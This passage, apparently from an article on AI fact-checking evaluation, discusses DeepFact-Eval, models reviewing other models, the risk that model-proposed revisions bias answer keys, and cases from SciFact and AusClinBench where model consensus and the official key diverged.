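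Huang and colleagues also tested models in the specialists' role. When one model reviewed another's work, the reviewer was always more accurate than the first model had been alone. The researchers plan to use models for most future updates and to bring specialists back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. They would do so because repeated revisions could bias the key toward the tendencies of the models that propose them.

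The same problem affects how well the models appear to agree with experts. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 matched 87.2% of the final labels, but the specialists had reviewed its arguments when settling them. Outside benchmarks avoid this problem. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after the researchers checked its disagreements with the key, because many of those disagreements came from problems with the labels or their attached evidence.

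When several models disagree with a key, an evaluator has good reason to look for a newer source, but should not change the answer because of that disagreement alone. On the rheumatic fever question in AusClinBench, 19 of 28 models were right and the key was wrong. On a question about medical billing, however, eight of nine models gave the same answer, which the official source contradicted.
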